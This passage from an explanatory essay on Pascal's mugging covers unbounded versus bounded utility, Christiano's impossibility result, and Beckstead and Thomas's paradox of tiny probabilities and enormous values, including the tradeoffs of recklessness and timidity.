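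In the follow-up, Mennen accepts that the frauds can outweigh the genuine offer, but adds a still larger honest world, which can then be matched by an equally large world of frauds. The result switches endlessly between gain and loss, as described earlier, and Mennen compares asking which side wins to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Mennen withdrew the earlier post's suggestion that someone with linear values should pay, because the answer depended on where one chose to stop considering possibilities.

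Linear values still have some appeal, because it seems odd that events in a place you will never affect could change the value of helping someone here. Mennen responds with a case in which Alice and Bob are both in danger and you can save only one. You learn that a copy of Alice has just left for a distant planet, where she will live out her life. Mennen takes this as a reason to save Bob, who has no copy.

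Alice might reasonably object that her copy's survival won't do her any good. Mennen argues that she can't have a preference about herself alone, because her copy, who has exactly the same thoughts, would then have a different preference. A commenter found this unconvincing, since two copies can think the same thought about "me" and each mean a different person. The commenter seems to be right, and the two Alices are no longer exact duplicates anyway once one is in danger and the other is on a spaceship.

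### One unit of concern

An agent can keep its utility bounded and still add it up person by person if it divides one unit of concern among everyone who exists. Saving everybody is then worth one unit, whether there are a thousand people or 3↑↑↑3.

If N people exist and the shares are equal, each person gets 1/N of a unit. This amounts to caring about the average, so the ratio in the running example is 10^-6, the same as under the leverage penalty and for the updateless agent who cares about averages. The factor of 1/N now describes how much you care about each of the N people, and your belief in the mugger's honesty stays at 10^-12.

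Moving the factor from belief to value solves the problem of the Muggle. You can accept the physicist's equations about dark energy, because you no longer assign them a prior of one in a googolplex. If the mugger opens the sky, you can update on that evidence normally, become confident in the story, and then pay. The mugger still can't gain by naming a larger number, because the most anyone can offer is the whole unit.

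The proposal also depends on how common frauds are, as the penalty does. If the trick world had 10^100 people and only one of them got a fraudulent offer, the loss from the wasted payment would be 10^-103 of a unit. The ratio would be 10^91, so you should pay.

In a follow-up, Mennen considers this the most promising way to keep linear values, but doubts there is a correct way to divide the unit. If physics supplies something like Yudkowsky's reality-fluid, you could give each person a share in proportion to it. Otherwise, the shares are just part of your preferences, and Mennen sees no good reason to care more about an experience here than the same experience somewhere else. Equal shares are impossible in an infinite universe, since infinitely many equal shares can't add up to one. A commenter replied that nobody can care about every part of such a universe equally, so anyone with preferences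 needs something like unequal shares.

The division limits only how much each person matters. If a single moment of pleasure could be arbitrarily good, utility would be unbounded again, so the proposal also needs a limit on how good one life can be.

### Why the sums fail to converge

Without some limit, the expected value of an action may not exist. To predict whether a coin will land heads, you can average the predictions of infinitely many hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. *Pascal's Muggle* notes that this works because no hypothesis can assign heads a probability above 1, so hypotheses contribute less and less to the average as they become less probable.

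If no outcome can be worth more than B, expected value cannot exceed B. Without such a limit, expected value can be infinite, as in the St Petersburg lottery, or the sum that defines it can never settle on a value, as happens when summing over honest and trick worlds.

Under a complexity penalty, any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate leads to infinite expected values. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* sketches why. A short program can draw a target value from a St Petersburg lottery and then search through possible outcomes until it finds one worth at least that much. The program has a fixed length, so its prior probability is above zero, and it contributes infinite expected value however small that probability is.

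The usual foundations of decision theory don't cover that case. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, but their theorem guarantees this only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. Leonard Savage's theorem covers infinitely many outcomes, but the utility function it produces is always bounded.

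### Christiano's impossibility result

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows that the problem doesn't come from writing values as numbers. Christiano's proof deals only with preferences between gambles, and doesn't even assume that you can compare every pair of them. It uses three assumptions:

- **Antisymmetry:** two gambles can't each be better than the other. It follows that no gamble is better than itself.
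- **Unbounded Utilities:** there is an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. A coin toss between nothing and the next prize is therefore better than having the current prize for certain.
- **Dominance:** if you replace every possible result of a gamble with a better one and keep the probabilities the same, the new gamble is better. This applies even if the gamble has infinitely many possible results.

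Now consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second and so on. Replace each result with a coin toss that is better than it:

| Probability | Original result | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | coin toss between nothing and prize 1 |
| 1/4 | prize 1 | coin toss between nothing and prize 2 |
| 1/8 | prize 2 | coin toss between nothing and prize 3 |
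| … | … | … |

By Dominance, the new gamble is better than the original. But the new gamble gives a 1/4 chance of prize 1, a 1/8 chance of prize 2 and so on, and a 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 chance of nothing. These are the same chances as in the original gamble, so the gamble is better than itself, which contradicts Antisymmetry.

You could give up Dominance by treating all infinitely good gambles as impossible to compare. Christiano finds the results very bad. Suppose you face a 1% chance of playing a game with infinite expected value and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture. On this view, you might not care if somebody swapped the two probabilities.

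Soares objected to a different step, in which the proof mixes infinitely many gambles into one. Perhaps a reasonable agent's beliefs could never take that form. Suppose you initially give the nth prize a probability proportional to 1/3^n. To believe you faced a gamble that gives it probability 1/2^n, you would have to raise its probability by a factor that grows without limit, as (3/2)^n. But evidence that you had a one-in-a-million chance of seeing can raise a probability by at most a factor of a million, so no evidence you could actually get would convince you that such a gamble was on offer.

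Christiano agreed that his proof assumes preferences over every possible probability distribution. The objection shows that unbounded utility can be consistent for an agent with the right prior, but that prior must make large values rare enough for the sums to converge, and a complexity penalty doesn't do that. The agent would need something like a leverage penalty on whole worlds. The reason for the original penalty was that few people can control the fates of many, which doesn't explain why a world with many people should be improbable.

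### The price of a ceiling

A ceiling of B lives removes both the divergence and the mugger's incentive to name larger numbers. If the honest world's weight is 2^-K, the policy of paying has an expected gain of at most 2^-K × B, whatever m and s are. The ceiling must therefore be low enough for the story's improbability to offset it. In the running example, K is 40, so refusing an offer that costs a thousandth of a life requires B to be below about a billion lives, fewer than there are people on Earth. If the mugger's story takes 332 bits, B can be as high as 10^97.

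Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, examine the drawbacks of such a limit. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and you die that night.

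If every swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts this kind of conclusion, and timid if it rejects one of the swaps however much the reward grows. The only other option is to deny transitivity. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid is the same as having a ceiling on value.

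Near the ceiling, a timid agent passes up enormous gains to avoid slight costs. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the limit. You can choose between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second option | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The other 70 orders of magnitude add almost nothing to the value of heads, so one more second of misery on tails can be enough to make you choose the first option. Heads and tails each have probability 1/2, so distrust of long shots can't explain that choice.

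A ceiling on total value can also make your choices depend on people you will never meet. If distant galaxies already contain enough flourishing lives to bring the world's value close to the limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people here would add almost no value. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) discusses this strange dependence on distant places and times as one of two arguments for accepting tiny chances of enormous goods.

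The same dependence can change whether you should pay the mugger. Suppose the mugger's story has a weight of 10^-100 and the ceiling is 10^96 lives, so the expected gain from paying is at most 10^-4 of a life. Your usual donation would save an expected 10^-3 of a life with the same money, so you refuse. Then you become 99% confident that, if the mugger is a fraud, distant galaxies hold enough people to bring value to the ceiling. Your donation now matters only in the remaining 1% of cases, so by paying you give up an expected 10^-5 of a life. If the mugger is honest and the world would be almost empty without the people he saves, the possible gain hasn't changed, so you should now pay.

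Beckstead and Thomas describe a less exotic case of the same kind. The inhabitants of a utopia have good evidence that the past was happy too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. Because the world's total value is probably near the ceiling already, a timid agent may choose an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone alive only if it isn't. A ceiling therefore stops the agent from taking some long shots but leads it to take others.

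Resisting a mugger who threatens people also requires a floor on how bad an outcome can be. This is harder to accept, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a great deal of it. With a floor, an agent in a sufficiently terrible world would have almost no reason to prevent more suffering.

Refusing all limits also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory must violate a dominance principle, much as in Christiano's proof, even if it doesn't use expected utility. With a few further assumptions, it must also rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward for certain. A mugger could then promise someone with those preferences eternal life, instead of a huge finite reward written in up-arrows.
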